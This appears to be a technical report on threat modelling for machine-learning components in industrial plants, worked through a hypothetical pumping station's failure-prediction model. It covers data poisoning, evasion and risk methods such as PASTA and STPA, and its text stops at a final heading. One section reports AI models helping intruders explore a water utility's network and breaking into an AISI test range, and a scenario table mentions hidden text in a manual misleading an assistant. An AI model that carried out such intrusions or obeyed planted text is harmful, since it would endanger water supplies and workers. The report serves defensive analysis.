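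Academic papers are a good source of branches for attack trees but a weaker basis for risk values. Researchers mostly publish attacks that work, often using access that a real intruder would struggle to get, and they rarely measure how often anyone attempts them. A plant that bases its risk scores on these papers may therefore overrate evasion attacks relative to simpler weaknesses such as shared passwords.

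### Does an attack on a model need a conventional attack first?

All three options in the example begin with a conventional attack, in which someone gains unauthorised access. Jaal and Bahsi write that conventional attacks may be a precondition for attacks on models "in most attack campaigns". If this is right, a plant can protect its models mainly by protecting everything around them. Halving the three access probabilities in the example would halve the risk at the root without changing the model.

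The claim is often true for poisoning in a closed plant. At the pumping station, the training data comes from the historian and the maintenance team, and an outsider would need a stolen password or something similar to reach either. But a technician can file false repair records with ordinary permissions. If the vendor pools data from several utilities, a dishonest customer could also poison the shared model by sending its monthly export.

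Evasion often doesn't require a break-in. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) sets out the conditions for different attacks as formal rules. One of its evasion rules has five conditions, none of which is a break-in: a malicious person, a model, a weakness to evasion, the ability to query the model, and knowledge of its task. The paper also includes an attacker who can manipulate an object in a camera's view. In a factory, this could be a supplier who wants substandard castings to pass a visual inspection. The supplier handles every casting before it is inspected, so they don't need access to the factory's network.

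Attacks that copy a model or extract its training data may also need no break-in if the service is open to the public or to paying customers. Nagaraja and Bahsi list an accessible query interface and a lack of query limits among the preconditions for extracting training data. These are system features or configuration mistakes, so a tree can contain several preconditions without including a conventional attack. Jaal and Bahsi point out that if the operator does limit queries, an attacker may need a conventional attack to get around the limit.

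The station's engineers should therefore check each branch separately. The operator who slows the pump during the hourly reading needs no stolen password, so this attack belongs in the tree as a fourth option, and better passwords would not prevent it. If its probability is 0.02, the probability at the root rises from 0.102 to about 0.120.

### Retraining loops, slow changes and new versions

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a definition in which an attack tree has no cycles, so a step cannot be one of its own causes. The station's retraining loop breaks this rule. Suppose a poisoned model rates worn pump bearings as healthy. Technicians stop inspecting those pumps and recording early signs of wear, so the next model has even less evidence that wear matters. To draw this as a tree, the analyst has to give each month its own nodes, so that April's model affects May's records and those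 records affect June's model.

The probabilities need a time period too. If the 0.036 for poisoning covers one monthly retraining, an attacker who keeps the same access can try again next month. With a fresh 0.36 chance each time, the probability of at least one success in a year is

0.10 × (1 − 0.64¹²) ≈ 0.0995.

This is almost equal to the probability of getting access in the first place. A data check that stops 60% of attempts looks useful over one month but does little against an attacker who keeps trying, unless a failed attempt leads someone to close the account. Repeated attempts are a realistic assumption, because an attacker who does not know the training schedule has to inject poisoned data several times, as Kravchik and colleagues note in their study of retrained attack detectors.

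Gradual damage is also hard to describe in an attack tree, because a goal is either achieved or not. Suppose the model catches 90% of approaching failures in January, 85% in March and 70% in June. The goal "the model misses a failing pump" does not change from false to true in any particular month. The analyst can rewrite it as "the model catches fewer than 80% of failures", but then a fall from 90% to 81% does not register. An attacker would have to use slow changes against some systems. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the operator retrains only on data that triggered no alert, so their poisoned data has to change gradually.

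Finally, the chance of fooling a model applies to only one version of it. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that a retrained detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a popular water treatment dataset. Kravchik and colleagues later showed that poisoning could succeed against detectors of a similar type. The station's value of 0.6 for false readings might fall to 0.2 after one retraining and rise again after the next. Schneier expected leaf values to change over time and advised recalculating the tree. Because the model changes every month, its leaf may need recalculating more often than the leaf for a stolen password, which works equally well from one month to the next. The vendor could keep a fixed set of altered readings, test each new version on it and send the success rate with the model file. This would give the engineers a measured value for one leaf, although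 an attacker who designs new readings for the new version may do better.

### Attack graphs

*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) defines one common type of attack graph as a directed graph whose leaves are facts about the system, whose internal nodes are attack steps and the privileges they give, and whose root is the attacker's final goal. Software generates the graph from known vulnerabilities and similar security knowledge, the configuration of the network and its computers, the security policy, and rules for how attacks work. Generating the graph this way addresses a criticism of attack trees by Jaal and Bahsi, who value the trees for showing scenarios but point out that they provide no model of the system and no systematic way to find threats.

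*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates attack graphs and tests it on a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. The program matches each device to published vulnerabilities, then follows every route that the attacker's current privileges allow. A flaw in the outer firewall let the simulated attacker into the buffer network but no further. When the researchers added a configuration error to the inner firewall, the attacker could reach the PLCs. Removing the flaw in the outer firewall closed every route from outside. A person drawing a tree could easily miss one of these routes, especially if the plant's diagrams are out of date.

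The graph can also be incomplete. The researchers classified about 3,560 vulnerabilities, and for 77% of them no rule identified what an attacker would gain. The program treats these as giving the attacker nothing, which avoids false alarms but may leave real attack routes out of the graph.

Miranda and colleagues calculate probabilities with the same multiplication and OR rules as the worked example, and their results show how much these rules can overstate the risk when paths share a step. They find 15 paths to one communications module, the TIM 1531 IRC, all ending with the same vulnerability, which has an exploitation probability of about 0.041. If that last step is a single event, the chance of reaching the module cannot be higher than 0.041, but they report 0.281. The formula treats each path as an independent attempt at the last step, which might suit 15 unrelated attackers but not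 one attacker looking for a way in. In addition, the exploitation probabilities estimate whether someone will exploit a flaw anywhere in the world, not whether an attack on this plant would succeed.

An ordinary attack graph cannot represent a learned component because it treats training data like any other file. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program for generating attack graphs, with rules that connect a model to its data, its training job and the service that runs it. One poisoning rule requires, among other things, that the attacker can write to both the training data and the labels, and that the operator retrains the model continuously. Such a graph could show how an attacker with a password for the historian could affect next month's model. It would record that retraining happens, but not how much damage each round does. The plant also has to describe its machine-learning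 pipeline in enough detail for the software, which may be difficult if the vendor keeps it private.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network deals directly with dependence. It is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The probability of any complete outcome is

*P*(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = ∏ *P*(*Xᵢ* | causes of *Xᵢ*).

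In the shared-foothold example, the stolen account would be one event with arrows to both poisoning and false readings. The network gives 0.074 automatically because the account appears only once.

It can also take in evidence. Suppose an intrusion detector raises an alarm in 80% of cases in which someone has stolen the account, and in 5% of cases in which nobody has. After an alarm, the probability of a stolen account rises from 0.10 to

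(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64,

and the probability that poisoning or false readings will succeed rises from 0.074 to about 0.48. An attack tree has no standard way to make this update.

Sridar (2025), in *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks*, shows how to convert an attack tree into a Bayesian network, using a car's infotainment system as the example. The leaves of the tree become the starting events of the network, and the AND and OR nodes become probability tables. Sridar then looks for the events that most influence whether the attacker compromises the system. However, the likelihoods come from subjective DREAD scores, and rescaling them does not make them probabilities.

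The weaknesses Sridar lists are reliance on experts, difficulty with large systems, a fixed structure and limited treatment of time. The probability tables grow quickly, since an event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Bayesian networks also cannot contain cycles, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these methods, separately discusses models that begin with cycles. A retraining loop is usually modelled with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same events for each time step. Each month's model would then depend on the previous month's records. An event can also have more than two states, so "share of failures caught" could be high, medium or low. Such a network handles loops and gradual damage much better than a tree, but someone has to estimate how each state leads to the next.

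The pumping station has three pumps and six recorded failures, so its engineers have almost no data to estimate those probabilities from. A one-page tree with the shared accounts marked is probably enough for them, if they recalculate it when the vendor delivers a new model. The vendor is better placed to build a dynamic network because it can run the same attacks against every version and has records from many stations.

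## What does PASTA add, and what does it leave open?

An outsider who tries every route in the missed-pump attack tree has about a 10% chance of success, but the tree doesn't include how often anyone would try or what the utility would lose if they succeeded. PASTA includes both. Its seven stages start with what the organisation could lose and end with a ranking of risks, and analysts can use STRIDE and attack trees in the stages between.

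The table below draws on VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*. VerSprite, a security firm, develops PASTA, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Business impact analysis, legal requirements | What to protect and what its loss would cost |
| 2. Technical scope | Equipment inventory, configuration records | The systems, suppliers and connections to analyse |
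| 3. Decomposition | Architecture documents | Data flow diagram with trust boundaries |
| 4. Threat analysis | The diagram, evidence about attackers | Plausible attackers and techniques |
| 5. Vulnerability analysis | Known flaws, data on which ones attackers use, test results | Weaknesses matched to threats |
| 6. Attack modelling | Threats and weaknesses | Attack trees, tested where possible |
| 7. Risk and impact | Attack trees, costs from stage 1 | Ranked risks and a choice of defences |

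### The seven stages at the pumping station

Stage one assigns a cost to each kind of mistake the failure-prediction model can make. Suppose a pump that fails without warning costs the utility $50,000 more than a planned repair, and an inspection costs $10,000 because the pump must be taken out of service. An inspection is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10,000/50,000 = 0.2. The station's alert threshold is 0.8, so the maintenance team gets no alert about a pump with a 50% chance of failing.

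The threshold also affects security. In the earlier three-sensor model, an attacker who controls only the vibration reading can hide a failing pump by lowering that reading by 0.51 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker would have to lower it by 2.8 standard deviations. Basing the threshold on maintenance costs would therefore make the attack much harder, though the team would get more false alerts.

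In stage two, the utility has to trace where its data goes after leaving the plant. The scope should include the vendor's training cloud, the software libraries used there, any outside model the vendor started from, and other customers' data if the vendor pools it. The utility may be unable to inspect some of these, but it can still write down its assumptions, such as "only the vendor's staff can start a training job", and check them against the contract.

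The station's data flow diagram already provides most of stage three's output. A learned component adds data provenance, a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it, who changed it and which model version used it. All the positive labels come from six failure records, so keeping a separate signed copy of them would take little effort and would reveal a deletion.

At stage four, analysts decide who might attack and how. A US water utility should consider the groups behind a recent series of attacks on American water systems. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes them as suspected Iran-linked groups. But these groups may have little interest in the prediction model. Hiding a failing pump takes patience and depends on a pump wearing out, so an attacker who wants quick disruption would probably attack the PLC instead. A technician with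 a grudge, or another of the vendor's customers, is a more plausible attacker for the model.

In stage five, analysts usually check software against public lists of known flaws. VerSprite recommends giving priority to flaws that attackers exploit, because fewer than 5% of published flaws are ever confirmed as exploited. These lists can cover the libraries that run the station's model, but they have no entry for the trained model, so analysts have to rely on the vendor's own tests on past failures and altered readings. Six failures make a weak test, even if the vendor keeps them out of the training data. A model that catches only 70% of failures in the long run would still catch all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

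Stage six uses attack trees, and VerSprite says that the strongest analyses also test the attack paths with simulated attacks. Such tests are risky in a plant, because even a failed attack can disrupt operations (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The model is the easiest part to test safely, because engineers can run a copy on recorded readings with no pump attached. They could test the stolen-password steps on a spare historian.

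Stage seven brings the numbers together:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

If an outsider makes one serious attempt every 20 years, and a pump starts to fail while the attack lasts, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.102 × $50,000, or about $255 a year. The utility should not spend much on defending the model against this threat alone. The result depends heavily on the attempt rate, which is a guess. VerSprite prefers a structured method to labels that an analyst assigns by intuition. One such method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses risk as probable financial loss. A dollar figure may be no more accurate than "low", but a colleague can see which of the three inputs to dispute.

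### Where STRIDE and attack trees fit

VerSprite describes mature PASTA as "connective tissue" between other frameworks, placing the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue at stage four and attack trees at stage six. It does not mention STRIDE, which fits well after the diagram is finished and before the evidence about attackers is considered. The station's engineers could ask the 93 STRIDE questions about the diagram, use the evidence to decide which of the resulting threats are plausible, and draw attack trees for the few that matter most.

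Engineers who start from the evidence may never list poisoning, because the known cases come from outside industrial plants. If they start from STRIDE, they list it and then record why they consider it unlikely, so that others can revise the judgement later.

*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) promotes a rival method but divides the work similarly. It uses STRIDE to find threats and attack trees to examine the highest-ranked ones, on the grounds that a tree is useful only once the analyst knows the attacker's goal. This is some independent support for combining the two, though not for PASTA itself. Beyer mainly criticises existing methods for concentrating on people who lack permission and neglecting those who misuse the permission they have. In Beyer's comparison, PASTA only partly covers authority spread across several organisations and does not cover collusion. The most plausible attackers of the station's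 model are insiders and customers, so at stage four the station's engineers should list everyone with legitimate access, including the vendor's staff.

### Attackers in research papers and in practice

Evidence about real attackers keeps a team from spending its budget on attacks that nobody attempts. There is little such evidence for learned components, and a lack of known cases is less reassuring the more attacks go unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 plants had run retrained models for a year and none had found a poisoned model. If the plants would have noticed every attack, the true rate is probably below 0.3% per plant per year (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If they would have noticed only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 3%.

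Research papers often assume more access than a real intruder would have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, of whom 201 answered every question. The researchers asked what outside parties could access in one of each participant's projects and compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

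| Attack | Common assumption in research | Access that participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) | Outsiders could reach both the training data and live inputs in 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The attacker knows the model and can change its inputs | 4.1% allowed both |
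| Black-box evasion | The attack needs 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% allowed a number in this range; about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed unlimited queries |
| Model extraction | The attack needs 100–100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12.2% allowed a number in this range |

Every attack was possible against some participants, so the research has some relevance. But participants tended to give outsiders either full access or none, while the papers concentrate on partial access. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access to data, queries, model or outputs.

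These percentages describe the access that companies grant, not the access an intruder can take. The company that runs the station would probably report that outsiders can reach neither its training data nor its model, yet someone with a stolen maintenance password could change the repair records. The survey is most useful for estimating how often an attack needs no break-in. The survey also did not sample plants at random. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and the largest industries they name are healthcare and cybersecurity. Carmakers and their suppliers made up only 9.2% of the sample.

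The share of data altered can also mislead when failures are rare. Deleting the two failures in the earlier poisoning example affects far less of the data than most of these papers assume, so the station's analysts should ask how many *failure* records an attacker can reach. Grosse and colleagues also found that 48.1% of participants adapt models made by third parties. An attacker who plants a backdoor in such a model doesn't need to tamper with the company's own training data, so the vendor's starting model belongs in the scope.

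A more recent user study is less useful for estimating likelihood, because it measured concern and education rather than what attackers could reach. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and separately had 15 students try two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot. Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With only 12 respondents, these correlations are suggestive at best. They are still a reason to include a security specialist at stage four, because the engineers who built the model may not think of attacks on it.

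### How AI tools change the likelihood

Past incidents are a weaker guide when attackers' tools are improving quickly. In January 2026, an intruder inside the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, told Anthropic's Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the model found a gateway to the utility's OT within hours and identified it as important, although the intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of OT. It then tried default and likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had breached the OT network. Dragos, which sells OT security, concluded that AI had saved the attacker time and effort without providing new OT-specific techniques.

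By August, attackers were also using AI to write scripts for industrial controllers, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The attackers search for controllers exposed to the internet, then use AI-written scripts that are disguised as monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They believe the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

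Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a test network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

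An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved an AISI simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Sabin reports that the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three produced a successful plan about 90% of the time. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out, but Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and better tools might have raised the scores.

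In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

For the station, AI could affect both likelihood inputs in the stage-seven formula. If it doubled the number of attempts and each of the three access probabilities in the attack tree, the chance of success would rise from 0.102 to 0.197, and the expected loss from about $255 to $985 a year. This may be too pessimistic, because if AI brings in less skilled attackers, the average attempt might be less likely to succeed. The analyst should change only the steps for which there is evidence. The incidents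 and tests above concern finding systems, guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. They don't show that AI has made it easier to get false repair records past the vendor's checks, although it may have. For a technician who already has write access to those records, doubling the other two access probabilities raises the chance of success only from about 0.40 to 0.45.

Small plants may see the largest change. An expert who charges for several weeks of work has little reason to attack a three-pump station, but an attack run that costs $50 can pay off even against a minor target. A plant's small size is therefore a poor reason to enter a low attempt rate.

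If an AI model can find the route to the historian in hours, a monthly review of the access logs comes too late to stop an intruder, though it may still catch altered records before the next retraining. Each likelihood estimate should have a date and an event that triggers a review, such as a new advisory about the station's brand of PLC. The National Cyber Security Centre now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

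### Is the full process worth the cost?

Beyer calls PASTA "heavyweight, expertise-intensive". Beyer is promoting a competitor, but VerSprite largely agrees. It acknowledges that a small team with many systems is unlikely to complete every stage in full for each one, and that PASTA's documentation does not specify a minimum version.

A full analysis that takes four people two weeks, or 320 hours, would cost $32,000 at $100 an hour. That equals 125 years of expected losses from the missed-pump threat at the original estimate, or about 32 years at the higher one. The analysis would also cover threats to the PLC and the historian, so only part of the cost is attributable to the model. Even so, a utility with three pumps should probably do much less. In a day or two, it could estimate the cost of a missed failure, reuse its existing diagram and draw one tree.

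The vendor has a better case for the full process. If it serves 200 similar stations, the same threat costs its customers about $51,000 a year in total, and one poisoned model could affect them all at once. The vendor can also test the model once and send the results to every customer. The utilities need these results for stages five and six but would struggle to produce them themselves.

There is little evidence on whether the extra work leads to better decisions. VerSprite has no data comparing the full process with a lighter one, and does not establish that even a light version is better than no threat modelling. It cites a survey in which more than 80% of enterprises used ATT&CK and 54% of those used it for threat modelling, but this measures the catalogue's popularity, and VerSprite acknowledges that the figures are not specific to PASTA. The solar power and hospital cases discussed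 earlier both used forms of STRIDE, and the pumping station's numbers are invented, so none of these examples can show how all seven stages would perform on an industrial AI system. A vendor could start to find out by running the full process for some of its stations and the two-day version for others, then comparing the weaknesses found and the cost of each.

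## What changes when a compromised model can affect machinery?

The PASTA analysis put the cost of a missed pump failure at $50,000, which covers the repair but not the harm to a town without water or to a technician standing beside a motor when its bearing seizes. In STRIDE, "someone tampered with the repair records" is a complete finding, but an engineer can't tell from it whether anything will break or what could prevent it.

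A list of security violations also leaves out losses that happen without an attacker. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface because the landing legs had produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. No component had failed and nobody had broken in. A model that rates a failing pump as healthy does the same harm whether the cause is poisoning, a loose sensor or an unfamiliar type of pump.

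### From a false prediction to a dry main

Suppose the bearing in pump 2 is wearing out, but the prediction service estimates the chance of failure at 0.3, below the alert threshold of 0.8. The maintenance team gets no alert and leaves the pump running. Ten days later the bearing seizes and the pump stops. If nothing else makes up the flow, pressure in the mains falls and the town loses its water supply. Low pressure can also let dirty water into the pipes through leaks.

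The station has three pumps and needs two of them at peak demand. Several barriers stand between the wrong estimate and the loss:

| Barrier | What it does | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vibration alarm | Alerts the operator above 7 millimetres per second, whatever the model's estimate | A loose or moved sensor, which also misleads the model |
| Routine inspection | A technician checks the pump with a handheld meter | The utility stops inspecting pumps that the model rates as healthy |
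| Temperature trip | Stops the motor before the bearing seizes | A wrong setting, or an attack on the safety system |
| Standby pump | The PLC starts it when pressure falls | The pump is out for repair, or someone has changed the PLC's program |
| Low-pressure alarm | Prompts the operator to start a pump by hand | A false pressure reading, or an operator who is out of practice |
| Storage tank | Supplies the town for a few hours | The tank is already low |

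The barriers are less independent than the table suggests. Moving one sensor defeats both the model and the vibration alarm, and people who trust the model may stop doing the inspection. Attackers can also reach safety systems. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) cites TRITON, the first malware designed to attack safety controllers, which attackers used against a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

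### STPA starts from the losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. FMEA starts from the ways a single part can fail, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Young and Leveson developed its security variant, STPA-Sec. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec follows similar steps but focuses on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats. The steps below follow Leveson and Thomas, and the example is the maintenance team's decision to take a pump out of service.

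Analysts begin with losses, meaning harm to anything the stakeholders value. The station's are injury (L-1), loss of the town's water supply (L-2) and damage to pumps or pipes (L-3). They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

- H-1: The station does not keep the mains above their minimum pressure [L-2].
- H-2: The station runs machinery outside its mechanical limits [L-1, L-3].
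- H-3: Staff work on machinery that can still move [L-1].

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the station must keep the mains above their minimum pressure". A wrong estimate from the prediction service is not on the list of hazards because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who listed it at this stage might overlook other causes.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. It separates commands from readings, which a data flow diagram shows with the same kind of arrow. The PLC controls the pump's speed, the operator controls the PLC through set points, and the maintenance team controls whether the pump is in service. The team's feedback consists of failure estimates, draft work orders and its own inspections. It uses these to form a belief about the condition of each pump,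 which STPA calls a process model.

Analysts then look for unsafe control actions. There are four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| Type | Unsafe control action at the station | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The team does not take pump 2 out of service when its bearing is about to fail | H-1, H-2 |
| Provided | The team takes pump 2 out of service at peak demand while pump 3 is under repair | H-1 |
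| Wrong time or order | The team opens pump 2 before cutting the power to its motor | H-3 |
| Wrong duration | The team returns pump 2 to service before testing the new bearing | H-2 |

Each entry needs its context, because taking a pump out of service is normally safe. The second row is easy to miss in a security analysis. A false alert at peak demand could leave the station with one working pump, so an attacker who wants to cut off the water may prefer a model that raises too many alerts to one that raises too few. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

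### Working backwards to the causes

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why staff might not carry out a safe one properly. To include security, Leveson and Thomas add a question about whether and how an adversary could introduce the same flaw. Most of the scenarios for the missed bearing have an accidental version and a deliberate one:

| Cause | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
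|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | The vibration sensor has come loose | An insider has moved the sensor |
| Wrong estimate | Past repairs gave readings like these the label "healthy" | Someone deleted failure records before retraining |
| Missing feedback | The prediction service has crashed, and the team takes silence to mean that all is well | An intruder blocks the estimates |
| Poor procedure | The procedure calls for an inspection only after an alert | Someone has raised the alert threshold |
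| Action goes wrong | The work order names the wrong pump | Hidden text in a manual makes the assistant name the wrong pump |

The same remedy often works against both accidents and attacks. A monthly check with a handheld meter can reveal a sensor that has come loose or been moved, and a separate "no estimate received" warning works for a crash or a blocked connection. The station can therefore justify some security measures by the accidents they prevent, even when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

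Sources disagree about how much effort STPA takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it used far fewer resources than traditional methods and found every scenario those methods found, plus many more. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. The STPA handbook describes the four types of unsafe action as provably complete, but a list of scenarios can still have gaps. Thomas has since proposed a more formal structure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find missing scenarios.

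Analyses of learned components often leave out the training process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that most studies analysed systems in operation. At the station, that would omit the retraining loop, so the engineers should also draw the vendor as a controller whose control action is to release a new model. That action would be unsafe if, for example, the vendor released a model trained without two of the six known failures while the station had stopped routine inspections. If the utility later lets a learned model choose the pump speed, *RL-STPA* (2026) may be a better starting point because it adapts the steps of STPA to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards how to control a process.

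### How this compares with STRIDE

An analyst who applies STRIDE to the diagram will quickly see that someone could copy the monthly data export. An analyst using STPA would find this threat only if the team had listed the loss of sensitive information. But STRIDE has no natural category for the case where the team removes a healthy pump at peak demand, because nobody has broken a rule.

A bachelor's thesis at TU Wien, *Combined Modeling Techniques for Safety and Security in Industrial Automation* (Chabrová, 2022), tested whether a method designed for security can also cover safety. It applied STRIDE-LM and a failure-attack-countermeasure (FACT) graph to a generic automated plant. STRIDE-LM adds a seventh category to STRIDE for lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one part of a network to another. A FACT graph joins a fault tree to attack trees. The thesis offers some indirect evidence,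 since it did not test STPA.

Chabrová used Microsoft's threat modelling tool for STRIDE-LM. The tool had no safety templates, so she had to add 14 attributes by hand, such as whether a machine could injure employees. Its 131-page report listed 879 threats. Each counted as either a safety or a security threat, and the report did not show how one threat could lead to another. The FACT graph started from a halt in production and traced the causes downwards. In one branch, a compromised pump could raise the pressure until a pipe leaked or burst.

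Chabrová concluded that the FACT graph was better suited to the task. But the comparison was uneven, because she applied STRIDE-LM to the whole plant and the FACT graph only to selected parts, and she left out the graph's countermeasures. She also acknowledged that another tool might have improved the STRIDE-LM results. An automated list is less likely than a hand-drawn graph to omit a threat that someone has already defined, because the graph depends on what its author remembers. That is a reason to use STRIDE to collect threats and a loss-based method to work out which matter.

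A control structure can add safeguards around an AI model. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) describes a model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators use the forecast to decide whether to act, for example by increasing ventilation. An independent, AI-free emergency shutdown closes the valves if hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the lowest concentration that can burn.

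Flehmig and colleagues argue that faults in the AI cannot compromise the shutdown. Their control structure supports this for faults in the model itself, but it also shows that the model receives copies of readings from the shutdown system's sensors. If those sensors read too low, the operators lose their early warning and the plant loses its last barrier. A list of threats to each component could include sensor tampering without showing that it can disable both protections at once.

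### Attack-fault trees

A fault tree has the same AND and OR nodes as an attack tree, but its leaves are accidental failures rather than attack steps. An attack-fault tree contains both. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates Kumar and Stoelinga's version with a drone that crashes into a person. The cause may be a damaged rotor or a loss of control over the flight path. Control can be lost when messages are lost, for example because an attacker floods the drone with traffic. Attackers can also exploit safety features. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) gives the example of someone who triggers a fire alarm to release a locked door.

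A calculation for the station shows why the two kinds of leaf belong in one tree. Suppose the town loses pressure if the model misses a failing pump and the standby pump then does not start. Ordinary error hides the failing pump in 10% of cases, an attack hides it in 0.5%, and the standby pump fails to start 2% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of losing pressure for each failing pump is

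[1 − (0.90 × 0.995)] × 0.02 ≈ 0.0021.

Without any attacks it would be 0.0020, so the attack hardly seems worth considering. But an attacker who can hide the failing pump may also be able to reach the PLC. If half of the successful attackers disable the standby pump as well, the chance becomes

0.005 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) + 0.995 × 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0045,

and attacks now account for more than half of it. Independent accidents rarely defeat two barriers together, but an attacker can do so on purpose. Separate safety and security analyses would both miss this, since the safety team would assume that the barriers fail independently and the security team might stop at the altered reading.

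There is no standard way to draw these trees. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) counts at least seven popular ways of combining or extending the two kinds, and *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) uses another that includes countermeasures. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes a 2023 survey by Nicoletti and colleagues, which found that no model precisely represents how safety and security interact. The trees mostly combine existing parts of fault and attack trees, so the analyst still has to notice, for example, that one password opens both the historian and the PLC.

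### Zones, conduits and security levels

The international standards series IEC 62443 helps with that kind of shared access by dividing a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. The communication channels between zones form conduits, which have their own requirements. Zones do not have to match Purdue levels. The station's PLC and its temperature trip may both be at Level 1, but they belong in separate zones if the trip has to keep working after an attacker takes over the PLC.

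The operator gives each zone and conduit a target security level, based on the kind of attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation |

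Vakhnovskyi applied the scheme to a greenhouse control platform that trains models in the cloud and shares them among more than 30 sites. He works for the company behind the platform and modelled no other vendor's system, but the case is similar to the pumping station's. He set targets of 1 to 2 for sensors and actuators, 2 to 3 for local controllers and 3 to 4 for the cloud.

Those targets make sense for each zone separately, since the cloud faces the internet and a sensor does not. They suit a learned component less well. Vakhnovskyi estimates that an attacker could imitate a carbon dioxide sensor with a current source costing about $30. If a vendor trains on such readings in a well-protected cloud, every site may rely on a model built from the weakest zone's data. Plant operators should therefore check which zones supplied the training data, as well as which zone holds the finished model.

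### What to check on the way back

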